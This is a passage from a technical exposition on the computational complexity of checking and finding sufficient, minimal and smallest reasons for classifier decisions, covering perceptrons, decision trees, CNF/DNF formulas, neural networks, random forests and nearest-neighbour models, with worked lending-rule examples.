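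A perceptron adds up a separate contribution from each feature. To find the completion of y with the lowest score, we can therefore choose the worst value for each free feature on its own: 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. The lowest score is

worst(y) = Σ wᵢyᵢ over the defined features + Σ min(0, wᵢ) over the undefined features.

If the perceptron accepts x, then y is a sufficient reason exactly when worst(y) ≥ t. Computing this one sum replaces the search through 2ᵏ completions, and Barceló and colleagues show that the check takes linear time.

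A perceptron with weights w = (3, 2, −1, 1) and threshold t = 2 accepts the input (1,1,0,1), because the score is 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6. If we fix only x1 = 1, the score is lowest when x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, where it is 3 − 1 = 2. This equals the threshold, so the perceptron still accepts and {x1} is sufficient. If the threshold were slightly higher, the perceptron would reject the completion (1,0,1,0), and {x1} would not be sufficient.

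Keeping only x2 gives a worst score of 2 − 1 = 1, so {x2} is not sufficient. Adding either x4 = 1 or x3 = 0 makes it sufficient. Fixing x4 raises the worst score by 1 because x4 can no longer drop to 0. Fixing x3 does the same because x3 can no longer rise to 1 and subtract 1 from the score. Fixing a feature can therefore matter even when its value is 0 and it contributes nothing to the input's score. Ranking features by how much they protect the decision will later give a way to find a smallest reason.

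For a rejected input, we find the completion with the highest score by setting free features with positive weights to 1 and those with negative weights to 0. If that score is below t, y is sufficient. The same perceptron rejects (0,0,1,1), whose score is 0. Keeping only x1 = 0 is not enough, since the other features can bring the score to 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If we also keep x2 = 0, the highest possible score is 1, so {x1, x2} is sufficient.

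Checking the worst completion shows whether the perceptron accepts all completions, but not how many it accepts. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the accepted completions is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, but takes polynomial time for FBDDs. A polynomial-time translation of perceptrons into decision trees or OBDDs would therefore make an apparently intractable counting problem easy. According to the FOIL paper, no such translation exists unless P = NP.

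### Neural networks

In a multilayer perceptron, a free feature usually feeds several hidden units. Setting it to 1 may raise one unit and lower another, and the effect on the output depends on the other features. The feature-by-feature method then fails because neither value of the feature is worst regardless of the others.

Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for these networks. Their proof starts from the tautology problem, which asks whether a Boolean formula is true under every assignment and is itself coNP-complete. They build a network that computes the formula, using ReLU units as logic gates. With inputs of 0 or 1, relu(1 − a) computes "not a", and relu(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". "Or" follows from these two, since "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". For f, after some simplification, the network computes

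- g = relu(x3 + x4 − 1), which is x3 ∧ x4,
- h = relu(1 − relu(1 − x2 − g)), which is x2 ∨ g, and
- relu(x1 + h − 1), which is f.

After building the network, we run it on any instance, such as the one with all zeros. If the network rejects the instance, the formula is not a tautology. If it accepts, we check whether (⊥,…,⊥) is a sufficient reason for that decision. Every instance is a completion of (⊥,…,⊥), so it is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore give a fast way to recognise tautologies. The hardness results in the paper hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

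Barceló and colleagues use such gaps to compare how interpretable different models are. They call one class of models strictly more *c-interpretable* than another for a given query if the query falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. For this check, FBDDs and perceptrons are more c-interpretable than neural networks, assuming P ≠ NP. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human judgment. The comparison also depends on model size, since a linear-time check on a tree is of little use if the tree is exponentially larger than the network it replaces. A polynomial-time translation from networks to trees would give a polynomial-time check for networks too, so no such translation exists unless P = NP.

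### The check as a verification query

In practice, people can check sufficient reasons for neural networks with existing *verifiers*, programs built to prove properties of networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard verification query, which consists of a network, a condition on the input and a condition that describes an unsafe output. The verifier returns "no" if some input meets the input condition and produces an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise.

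To check a proposed reason, we use an input condition that fixes the features in the reason and lets the others vary within their ranges. The unsafe outputs are those that give a different class. The answer "yes" then means that the reason is sufficient, and "no" means that a counterexample exists.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs and two classes. The input (0,1,1) gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so class 2 wins. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient, they fix both at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden unit has weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives scores of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2's lowest possible score is higher than class 1's highest, so class 2 wins whatever the first feature is,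 and the second and third features are sufficient.

The ranges in this example are exact because all the weights are positive. In general they can be too wide. Suppose a network accepts when relu(x1) + relu(1 − x1) ≥ 1. For x1 between 0 and 1, the sum is exactly 1, so the network always accepts. But each unit on its own ranges from 0 to 1, and adding the ranges gives 0 to 2, which doesn't rule out a rejection. A verifier that relies on such bounds can prove that a reason is sufficient, but when it fails to, the reason may still be sufficient. Exact verification is possible for ReLU networks but takes more computation.

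Verifiers usually work with real-valued inputs, so the result of a check can depend on whether a free feature is limited to 0 and 1 or can take any value between them. For example, a network that accepts when relu(2x1 − 1) + relu(1 − 2x1) ≥ 1 accepts x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 but rejects x1 = 0.5. If x1 is binary, no feature value needs to be fixed to guarantee acceptance, yet a verifier that searches the whole interval correctly reports a counterexample. A proof over the interval also holds for binary features, but a counterexample may use a value that a binary feature can't take.

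Bassan and colleagues call the verification query NP-complete, whereas Barceló and colleagues call the check coNP-complete, because they count opposite answers as "yes". "Is there an input that produces an unsafe output?" is in NP, since such an input is a certificate. "Is the reason sufficient?" has the opposite answer, so it is in coNP. A program that answers one question also answers the other, so the label makes no difference to its running time. The label matters when we put another quantifier in front of the check, because "there exists … there exists" stays in NP but "there exists … for all" leads to Σ2.

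### When acceptances and rejections differ in cost

For decision trees, diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks, a model for the opposite decision is easy to build, so AllPos and AllNeg are equally hard. For formulas in CNF they are not. The rule f has the CNF

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4).

A formula of this kind is true for all completions of y exactly when every clause is. A clause is true for all completions if y makes one of its literals true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Otherwise, we can choose values for the free features that make the clause false, unless it contains both a variable and its negation. We can therefore check AllPos(y) by looking at each clause once. For example, {x1, x3, x4} makes a literal true in each of the three clauses, so it is a sufficient reason for (1,1,1,1). But {x1, x4} makes no literal true in x2 ∨ x3, and setting x2 = x3 = 0 gives the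 counterexample (1,0,0,1).

AllNeg(y) is harder because clauses can conflict. For example, when x1 = 0 in (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2), each clause can be satisfied on its own, but the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = 0, so no completion satisfies both. In a long formula, a conflict may involve many clauses. When y = (⊥,…,⊥), AllNeg(y) holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding this is coNP-complete.

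For formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an "or" of conjunctions, the difficulty of the two checks is reversed, because negating a CNF gives a DNF of the same size and swaps the two classes. AllNeg(y) is easy to check because it holds exactly when each conjunction contradicts y or itself. For example, f can be written as (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4). Setting x1 = 0 contradicts both conjunctions, so it is a sufficient reason for any rejection with x1 = 0. AllPos is coNP-complete, since with nothing fixed it is equivalent to checking whether the formula is a tautology.

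| Representation | Checking a reason for an acceptance (AllPos) | Checking a reason for a rejection (AllNeg) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, OBDD, FBDD | Linear time | Linear time |
| d-DNNF circuit | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Perceptron | Linear time | Linear time |
| CNF formula | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| DNF formula | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Decision diagram with repeated tests | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
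| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

If a bank wrote its lending rule as a long CNF formula, it could quickly check a proposed reason for accepting an applicant, but checking a proposed reason for rejecting one might take too long to be practical.

Restricting the clauses can remove this imbalance. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues point to two kinds of CNF for which both checks take polynomial time. They are 2CNFs, where every clause has at most two literals, as in the CNF for f above, and Horn formulas, where every clause has at most one variable without a negation. Satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time for both kinds, and fixing features leaves a formula of the same kind.

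*Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) considers families of CNFs between these easy and hard extremes, indexed by a number k. For each fixed k, *clausal entailment*, or checking whether a formula implies a given clause, takes polynomial time. AllNeg(y) is a query of this kind, since it holds exactly when the formula implies that at least one feature differs from its value in y. A larger k makes the query slower but allows shorter formulas for some functions.

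## Finding a minimal reason by dropping one feature at a time

MinimalSR is much easier to check than its definition suggests, because we can ignore nearly all proper parts of the proposed reason. The definition requires a counterexample for every proper part, and a reason with 20 features has 2²⁰ − 1 of them, over a million. This "for all … there exists" pattern suggests the class Π2, one level above the coNP check for a single reason.

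### Monotonicity

Adding more of x's feature values to a sufficient reason for x keeps it sufficient. Suppose y is a sufficient reason for x and y ⊆ y′ ⊆ x. Any completion of y′ has all the feature values in y, so it is also a completion of y, and the classifier gives it the same class as x. Therefore y′ is sufficient too. It follows that if a partial instance contained in x is not sufficient, no part of it is sufficient either.

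The proof assumes nothing about M, so it works for every classifier. It does rely on the requirement that every completion keep the class, and the property can fail if we only require most completions to keep it.

We can test whether a sufficient reason y is minimal by dropping one feature at a time. Let y − i be y with feature i undefined. Any proper part z of y leaves out some feature i that y defines, so z ⊆ y − i. By monotonicity, if z is sufficient, then y − i is too. Therefore y is minimal exactly when y − i is not sufficient for any feature i that y defines. A reason with 20 features needs 20 tests instead of about a million, one for each proper part.

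We can put this into the formula itself. In the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues define a predicate for "z is y with one feature dropped":

Adj(z,y) = z ⊂ y ∧ ¬∃w (z ⊂ w ∧ w ⊂ y)

MinimalSR(x,y) is then equivalent to SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z (Adj(z,y) → ¬SR(x,z)). Adj is syntactic, so the quantifiers that depend on the classifier still form the pattern ∀∃, but at most n values of z now need to be checked. Some later query languages build in this restriction with guarded quantifiers that range over single features.

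### What it costs to recognise a minimal reason

If a model lets us check sufficiency in polynomial time, we can decide minimality with at most n + 1 such checks. Decision trees, FBDDs, d-DNNF circuits and perceptrons all allow this. The form of the query gives a weaker upper bound for these models. Even when AllPos and AllNeg can be evaluated in polynomial time, MinimalSR has one remaining universal quantifier, which by itself would only place it in coNP.

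For a perceptron, a single pass is enough. Dropping feature i from a reason for an acceptance lowers the worst score by |wᵢ| if x has the favourable value of that feature, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The reason is minimal exactly when every feature's reduction is larger than the margin worst(y) − t. In the earlier example with weights (3, 2, −1, 1), threshold 2 and input (1,1,0,1), the reason {x1,x4} has a worst score of 3 and a margin of 1. Dropping x4 lowers the worst score by 1, which is not larger than the margin, so the reason is not minimal. For {x2,x4}, the margin is 0 and the reductions are 2 and 1, so this reason is minimal.

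For models in general, y is minimal if it is sufficient and every y − i fails. The first condition is in coNP. The second is in NP, because a list of at most n counterexamples, one for each dropped feature, certifies it. Questions that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition form the class *DP*, also called BH₂. *Propositional Independence* (2011) gives its standard complete problem as SAT-UNSAT, the problem of deciding, for two formulas φ and ψ, whether φ is satisfiable and ψ is unsatisfiable. Two calls to a SAT solver answer any question in DP. The class lies inside both Σ2 and Π2, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller than either.

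Recognising a minimal reason is also as hard as anything in DP. To see this, take any φ and ψ, add a new variable a, and consider the classifier

g = ¬ψ ∧ (a ∨ ¬φ).

Let x be any instance with a = 1. Is {a} a minimal reason for its class?

- If ψ is unsatisfiable, g reduces to a ∨ ¬φ. Then {a} is sufficient, and we can drop a exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.
- If ψ is satisfiable, {a} is never minimal. Setting a = 1 leaves ¬ψ, which rejects some inputs. If it accepts others, {a} is not sufficient. If it rejects them all, g rejects everything, and the empty reason is already sufficient.

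So {a} is minimal exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not. Goldsmith, Hagen and Mundhenk (2008), in *Complexity of DNF minimization and isomorphism testing for monotone formulas*, state the general result that recognising a prime implicant of an arbitrary formula is DP-complete. The result carries over to multilayer perceptrons because we can turn a formula into a network of similar size. An analogous result holds for *prime implicates*, the minimal clauses that a formula implies; *Prime Implicates and Prime Implicants* (2014) credits it to Marquis in 2000.

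A random forest classifies by a majority vote of decision trees. Each tree is easy to explain on its own, but Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that recognising a minimal reason for a forest is DP-complete. They start from a DNF with k conjunctions and build one small tree for each, which votes 1 when its conjunction is true. They then add k − 1 trees that always vote 1. If at least one conjunction is true, at least k of the 2k − 1 trees vote 1, and otherwise only k − 1 do. The forest therefore computes the DNF, and its minimal reasons for accepting inputs are the DNF's prime implicants.

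### The deletion algorithm

To find a minimal reason, we start with the whole instance, which is always sufficient, and go through the features in some order. For each feature, we check whether the current reason stays sufficient without it. If it does, we drop the feature permanently. Otherwise, we keep it.

One pass over the features is enough. Suppose we kept feature i because dropping it would have made the reason we had at that point insufficient. The final reason is a subset of that earlier one, so by monotonicity, dropping i from it would also make it insufficient.

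For the lending rule f = x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)) and the applicant (1,1,1,1), two orders give two different answers:

| Step | Order x1, x2, x3, x4 | Order x4, x3, x2, x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x2,x3,x4} fails on (0,1,1,1), so keep x1 | {x1,x2,x3} is sufficient, so drop x4 |
| 2 | {x1,x3,x4} is sufficient, so drop x2 | {x1,x2} is sufficient, so drop x3 |
| 3 | {x1,x4} fails on (1,0,0,1), so keep x3 | {x1} fails on (1,0,0,0), so keep x2 |
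| 4 | {x1,x3} fails on (1,0,1,0), so keep x4 | {x2} fails on (0,1,0,0), so keep x1 |
| Result | {x1,x3,x4} | {x1,x2} |

The algorithm returns the longer reason exactly when it tests x2 before both x3 and x4, which happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders. In general, the algorithm can return any minimal reason if it tests the features outside that reason first. It drops all of those features, and then it can't drop any others because the reason is minimal.

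The algorithm makes n sufficiency checks, so it runs in polynomial time if each check does. The general method described earlier needs up to 2n existence checks, which can be harder.

Some representations allow a faster version. For a CNF formula, *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) notes that shrinking an implicant to a prime implicant takes linear time. One way is to count, for each clause, how many of its literals the current reason makes true. We can drop a feature if every clause it satisfies has a count of at least two. For the CNF x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4) and (1,1,1,1), the counts are 1, 2 and 2. Dropping x2 leaves every count at 1, so the remaining three features must stay.

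For checks that require a SAT solver, Izza and Marques-Silva describe the task with two groups of clauses. The "hard" clauses encode the forest and require it to output a different class from the one it gives x. The "soft" clauses fix each feature to its value in x. Together they are unsatisfiable, because the forest gives x only one class. Dropping a soft clause frees a feature, and the features still fixed form a sufficient reason as long as the clauses stay unsatisfiable. A minimal reason is thus a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and any existing program that extracts such subsets will find one.

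Unless P = NP, no method can find a minimal reason in polynomial time for every kind of model. The empty reason is sufficient exactly when the classifier gives every input the same class, and it is then the only minimal reason. Any algorithm that finds a minimal reason therefore also determines whether the classifier is constant, which for formulas includes the tautology problem. The argument applies even to *decision lists*, chains of "if … else if …" rules, because a list can test the conjunctions of a DNF one after another. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that a minimal reason for a decision list cannot be found in polynomial time unless P = NP, whereas one for a decision tree can.

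A minimal reason can be far longer than the shortest one. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues use a classifier that accepts when the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. The all-ones instance has exactly two minimal reasons, one for each group. With n = 1 and p = 99, one has a single feature and the other has 99. The deletion algorithm always drops the feature it tests first, since the other group still guarantees acceptance, and then must keep that entire group. If it starts with the single feature, it returns the reason with 99. With a random order, the chance of this is only 1 in 100, but the user gets no warning when it happens.

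### How many minimal reasons there are

A single decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons. If a perceptron accepts when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, then any 10 features form a minimal reason for accepting the all-ones instance, so that decision has 184,756 minimal reasons. No decision by a classifier with 20 features can have more, because no minimal reason contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits a family of sets with this property to that size.

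Small decision trees can also have very many minimal reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a recursive description of the minimal reasons for an instance x. For any feature, let f₁ be the classifier with that feature fixed at x's value and f₀ the classifier with it fixed at the opposite value. The minimal reasons that leave the feature out are the minimal reasons for f₁ ∧ f₀. Those that include it are the feature plus a minimal reason for f₁ that does not guarantee f₀. In the lending rule, choosing x2 gives f₁ = x1 and f₀ = x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4. The minimal reason without x2 is {x1,x3,x4}, and adding x2 to {x1} gives the other, {x1,x2}.

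Suppose a complete tree tests a different feature at every node, and its bottom tests accept on 1 and reject on 0. If each of the root's two subtrees has p minimal reasons at the all-ones instance, the whole tree has p² that omit the root's feature and p that include it, or p(p + 1) in total. A single test has one minimal reason, and adding levels one at a time raises the number to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 for a tree with only 63 tests.

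Some representations limit this growth. A DNF with k conjunctions has at most 2ᵏ − 1 prime implicants, and *k term DNF* reports that some DNFs reach this bound. Even when there are exponentially many minimal reasons, we may be able to list them with only polynomial time between one and the next. Izza and Marques-Silva cite such a result for linear classifiers.

### The complete reason

A list of three million reasons is of little use, but we can represent them all compactly. Darwiche and Hirth build a circuit for the complete reason, which is the disjunction of all the minimal reasons for a decision. They build it without listing the minimal reasons, and prove that its prime implicants are exactly those reasons.

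Their construction turned out to be a form of quantification. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, define the universal quantification of a literal ℓ in a formula φ as

∀ℓ·φ = (ℓ ∨ φ|¬ℓ) ∧ φ|ℓ,

where φ|ℓ is φ with ℓ set to true. An instance that contains ℓ satisfies the new formula if it satisfies φ. An instance that contains ¬ℓ must satisfy φ and continue to satisfy it when we flip ¬ℓ to ℓ. The operation therefore removes the instances whose acceptance relies on ¬ℓ. The order in which we quantify several literals does not matter.

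To get the complete reason for an accepted instance, we quantify all of its literals. Take the applicant (1,0,1,1), whose literals are x1, ¬x2, x3 and x4. For ¬x2 we get

∀¬x2·f = (¬x2 ∨ f|x2) ∧ f|¬x2 = (¬x2 ∨ x1) ∧ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4) = x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4.

This removes three of the five applicants that f accepts, (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,0,0), because they would lose the loan without the house. Quantifying x1, x3 and x4 changes nothing, because the formula doesn't depend on their negations. The complete reason is x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4, so {x1,x3,x4} is the only minimal reason. For (1,1,1,1), all the literals are positive and f contains no negations, so the complete reason is f itself, and its prime implicants are the two minimal reasons we already know.

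On a CNF, quantifying ℓ means deleting ¬ℓ from every clause. For a rejected instance, we start from ¬f, which has the CNF (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4). For the applicant (0,1,1,1), we delete ¬x2, ¬x3 and ¬x4, which leaves ¬x1. This matches the earlier result that having no job is the only minimal reason for this rejection.

Darwiche and Marquis also give a linear-time method for decision trees, OBDDs and the wider class of Decision-DNNF circuits. If a test's literal in x is ℓ, and its branches for ℓ and ¬ℓ are α and β, quantification turns the test into α ∧ (ℓ ∨ β). This means that the branch x takes must succeed, and either we fix the feature or the other branch must succeed too. For the tree with 63 tests, this gives a circuit with at most 126 gates that represents all 3,263,442 minimal reasons.

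The resulting circuit is *monotone*, meaning that no variable appears both with and without a negation. We can then check any proposed reason with one evaluation, by setting its literals to true and all the others to false and seeing whether the output is true. Goldsmith and colleagues show that recognising a prime implicant of a monotone formula needs only a logarithmic amount of working memory, so it can be done in polynomial time. For an arbitrary model, the hard part is therefore building the complete reason.

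The complete reason also shows how to overturn a decision. In an admissions example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), an applicant's rejection has two minimal reasons. The first is a failed interview and a failed essay, and the second is a failed interview, a low SAT score and a medium grade average. The prime implicates of the complete reason are {interview}, {SAT score, essay} and {grades, essay}. Each is a minimal set of features that could reverse the rejection if they changed, and every minimal reason contains at least one feature from each set. Izza and Marques-Silva call these sets *contrastive explanations*. For f at (1,1,1,1), they are {x1}, {x2,x3} and {x2,x4}.

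### Two kinds of universal quantifier

FOIL's ∀ ranges over whole vectors and is used in statements that are true or false of a classifier, whereas quantifying a literal acts on one feature and turns a classifier into another classifier.

AllPos is most closely related to the quantification of a whole Boolean variable X, defined as ∀X·φ = φ|x ∧ φ|¬x. If we quantify every feature that y leaves undefined and then insert y's values, the result is true exactly when AllPos(y) is. For example, quantifying x3 and x4 as variables turns f into x1 ∧ x2, which is true at y = (1,1,⊥,⊥). Darwiche and Marquis prove that quantifying a variable is the same as quantifying both of its literals. For each feature, the complete reason quantifies only the literal in x. Quantifying both literals of every feature would reduce f to "false", since f does not accept every input.

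FOIL can still describe the complete reason. An instance z satisfies it exactly when z contains some sufficient reason for x:

Full(z) ∧ ∃y (SR(x,y) ∧ y ⊆ z)

This has the "there exists … for all" form of Σ2, but monotonicity lets us drop the outer quantifier. Any suitable y lies inside the part that x and z share, so if y is sufficient, the whole shared part is too. We therefore only need to check the shared part. For x = (1,0,1,1) and z = (1,1,0,0), the shared part is {x1}, which is not sufficient, so z does not satisfy the complete reason.

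The linear-time method for literals works only when all the quantifiers are the same type. Darwiche and Marquis point out that a polynomial-time algorithm for sequences that mix ∃ and ∀ would imply P = NP, even for OBDDs.

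## Finding a smallest reason: an existential quantifier before a universal one

For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the lending rule f has two minimal reasons, {x1,x2} and {x1,x3,x4}, and the first is easier to put in a letter. To ask for short reasons in general, we add a bound. Given a classifier M, an instance x and a number k, does x have a sufficient reason with at most k features? In symbols:

∃y (SR(x,y) ∧ |y| ≤ k)

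Here |y| is the number of features that y defines. FOIL cannot compare sizes, so the bound on |y| must be stated outside the logic. Since SR contains a "for all" over completions, the question has the "there exists … for all" form of Σ2.

Dropping features one at a time may not find a smallest reason. It is enough for checking that a reason y is minimal, because every competitor of y is contained in y, and monotonicity lets us check only the largest ones, which drop a single feature. But a shorter reason can use any features of x, including ones that are not in y. For example, getting from {x1,x3,x4} to {x1,x2} requires adding x2 as well as removing x3 and x4. Some order of deletions from x does lead to a smallest reason, but we would need to know that reason to choose the order.

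We could also try every set of k features. For a fixed k such as 3, this takes about n³ checks. But k is part of the input, and with 50 features and k = 10 there are about ten billion sets.

If we can check a reason for a model's decision in polynomial time, the question is in NP, because a short reason is its own certificate. The inner "for all" then doesn't raise the complexity above NP. If checking is coNP-complete, the question may be as hard as any problem in Σ2. These are upper bounds, and the actual complexity for perceptrons is lower.

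### Decision trees and diagrams

Finding a smallest sufficient reason can be hard even when checking one is trivial. Given a graph, let the classifier be the conjunction of the clauses (u ∨ v), one for each edge between vertices u and v. It accepts the all-ones instance, and a set of features is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly when it contains an endpoint of every edge. Such a set is a *vertex cover*, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

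Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete for decision trees too. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a directed graph without cycles has a *dominating set* of at most k vertices. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has an arrow from a vertex inside it. They turn the graph into a tree with one feature per vertex, whose sufficient reasons for the all-ones instance are the graph's dominating sets.

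Consider a graph with arrows a → b, b → c and b → d. The main path of the tree tests the vertices against the direction of the arrows, in the order d, c, b, a, and continues as long as the value is 1. It accepts if all four are 1. When a vertex has the value 0, the tree tests the vertices with arrows into it and accepts if at least one is 1:

- If d = 0 or c = 0, the tree accepts exactly when b = 1.
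- If b = 0, it accepts exactly when a = 1.
- If a = 0, it rejects, because no arrow leads into a.

Suppose we fix the features in a dominating set D at 1. If a completion leaves the main path at some vertex v, then v = 0, so v is outside D. Some vertex in D has an arrow to v, and its value is 1, so the tree accepts. Conversely, suppose D does not dominate some vertex v. We set v to 0, the vertices after v in the graph's order to 1, and every earlier vertex outside D to 0. This completion leaves the main path at v, and every vertex with an arrow into v is 0, so the tree rejects.

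In the example, {a,b} and {a,c,d} each dominate the graph. Both are minimal reasons, but only {a,b} is smallest. If the deletion algorithm tests b first, it returns {a,c,d}.

If each subtree also tests its features in the opposite direction to the arrows, all paths in the tree follow one order, so merging its leaves gives an OBDD. The question is therefore also NP-complete for OBDDs, FBDDs and d-DNNF circuits, since all three allow polynomial-time checks.

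### Perceptrons

For a perceptron, we can find a smallest reason by ranking the features. The earlier example has weights (3, 2, −1, 1) and threshold 2, and it accepts (1,1,0,1). With every feature free, the worst score is −1. Fixing a feature at its value in x raises the worst score by the amount we would lose by freeing it again:

| Feature | Weight | Value in x | Loss from freeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
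| x1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A set of features is a sufficient reason when its losses add up to at least 3, because the worst score, −1, is 3 below the threshold. Taking features from the top of the ranking, we reach 3 with x1 alone, so {x1} is the smallest reason. The set {x2,x4}, which we already know to be minimal, also reaches exactly 3 but uses two features.

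Barceló and colleagues prove that this greedy method always works. Exchanging a feature in a sufficient reason for an unused feature higher in the ranking never lowers the worst score, so the reason stays sufficient. Repeating the exchange turns any sufficient reason with j features into the top j features. To answer the yes-or-no question, we therefore only need to check whether the top k features are sufficient.

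The deletion algorithm also finds a smallest reason here if it tests the features in order of increasing loss. In the example, it drops x4, x3 and x2 and returns {x1}. This method relies on every feature counting equally towards the size. If some features were harder to disclose than others and we wanted the reason with the least total difficulty, we would have a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

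### Neural networks

Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is Σ2-complete for multilayer perceptrons. It is in Σ2 because we can guess the k features and use an NP oracle to check whether any completion changes the class. They prove hardness by reducing from Shortest Implicant Core, which Umans proved Σ2-complete in 2001. In that problem, we are given a DNF formula, one of its conjunctions (the *core*) and a number k, and must decide whether some set of at most k literals from the core implies the formula.

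This is almost the question about sufficient reasons, except that an instance gives a value to every variable and the core may not. A reason could then use a variable from outside the core. For example, take the formula

(x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x5) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4 ∧ ¬x5) ∨ (x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)

with the last conjunction as the core and k = 3. No three literals of the core imply the formula. For instance, x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 fails when x4 = x5 = 0. But an instance that contains the core also has a value for x5. If x5 = 1, the features {x1,x2,x5} form a sufficient reason, and if x5 = 0, {x3,x4,x5} do. Either way the instance has a reason with three features, although the answer to the original question is no.

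The researchers solve this by making any reason that relies on outside variables too large. They join k + 1 copies of the formula with "and". The copies share the core variables, but each has its own version of every other variable. A reason with at most k features must leave all the outside variables of at least one copy free. That copy must still be true for all completions, so the core literals in the reason imply it on their own. With four copies of x5, the shortcut {x1,x2,x5} grows from three features to six. After this change, the two questions have the same answer, and a network can compute the new formula with ReLU gates as before.

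Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that later papers proved similar hardness results for ensembles of trees.

Finding a reason at most, say, ten times as long as the smallest is also hard. If a network accepts every input, the smallest reason is empty, so a method with this guarantee must return the empty reason. Such a method would therefore recognise constant networks, which is coNP-hard.

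### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label among the examples closest to it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the computational difficulty of finding reasons depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours counted, which is odd and fixed in each case.

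| Features and distance | Voters | Checking a reason | Is there a reason with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, Euclidean distance | Any | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Real numbers, sum of absolute differences | 1 | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Real numbers, sum of absolute differences | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard, exact class open |
| Binary, number of differing features | 1 | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
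| Binary, number of differing features | 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete |

With Euclidean distance, the points closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, so each class is a union of polynomially many regions described by linear inequalities. Linear programming can check whether any of these regions contains a completion of the proposed reason.

For binary features and one voter, it is enough to try one completion per stored example of the opposite class, with the free features set to that example's values. Suppose some other completion z gets the opposite class because its closest example is e. If we change r free features of z to match e, the distance to e falls by r and the distance to any other example falls by at most r, so e remains the closest.

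Finding a smallest reason is still hard, and the proof again uses vertex covers. The instance is all zeros. Each edge of the graph gives a negative example with 1s at its two endpoints and two positive "guards", each with only one of those 1s. If we fix a vertex cover at 0, every negative example is farther from any completion than one of its guards is, so all completions are positive. If the fixed set misses an edge, the negative example for that edge is a completion.

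With binary features, going from one voter to three or more moves both problems up a level. The proof for smallest reasons uses a graph question that already has two quantifiers: is there a set S of at most p vertices such that no vertex cover with at most q vertices contains S? The proof constructs a classifier in which choosing S means choosing the features to fix, and a vertex cover that contains S gives a completion with the opposite class.

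### Verifying that a reason is smallest

Suppose we have a reason with k + 1 features and want to decide whether it is a smallest one. If we can check sufficiency in polynomial time, this problem is in coNP, because we can check any smaller reason offered as a counterexample. For decision trees, a short construction shows that the problem is coNP-complete.

Let T be a tree that accepts x. Add k + 1 new features to x, all with the value 1, and build a classifier that accepts if all the new features are 1 or T accepts. This classifier is a tree that tests the new features one after another, accepts if all are 1, and continues with a copy of T as soon as one is 0. The new features form a sufficient reason. Any sufficient reason that omits at least one of them must contain a sufficient reason for T, since T doesn't use the new features. The set of new features is therefore a smallest sufficient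 reason exactly when T has no sufficient reason for x with at most k features. Deciding whether a sufficient reason is smallest is coNP-hard, because deciding whether T has a sufficient reason with at most k features is NP-complete.

The same construction works for networks, where the claim becomes "for every smaller set there is a completion that changes the class". Deciding whether this claim holds is Π2-complete.

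| Model | Checking sufficiency | Is there a reason with at most k features? | Verifying that a reason is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, OBDD, FBDD, d-DNNF | Polynomial time | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete | Π2-complete |

So a customer with access to the bank's decision tree could quickly confirm that a reason is minimal, but might have no quick way to confirm that no shorter reason exists.

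### Alternating between candidates and counterexamples

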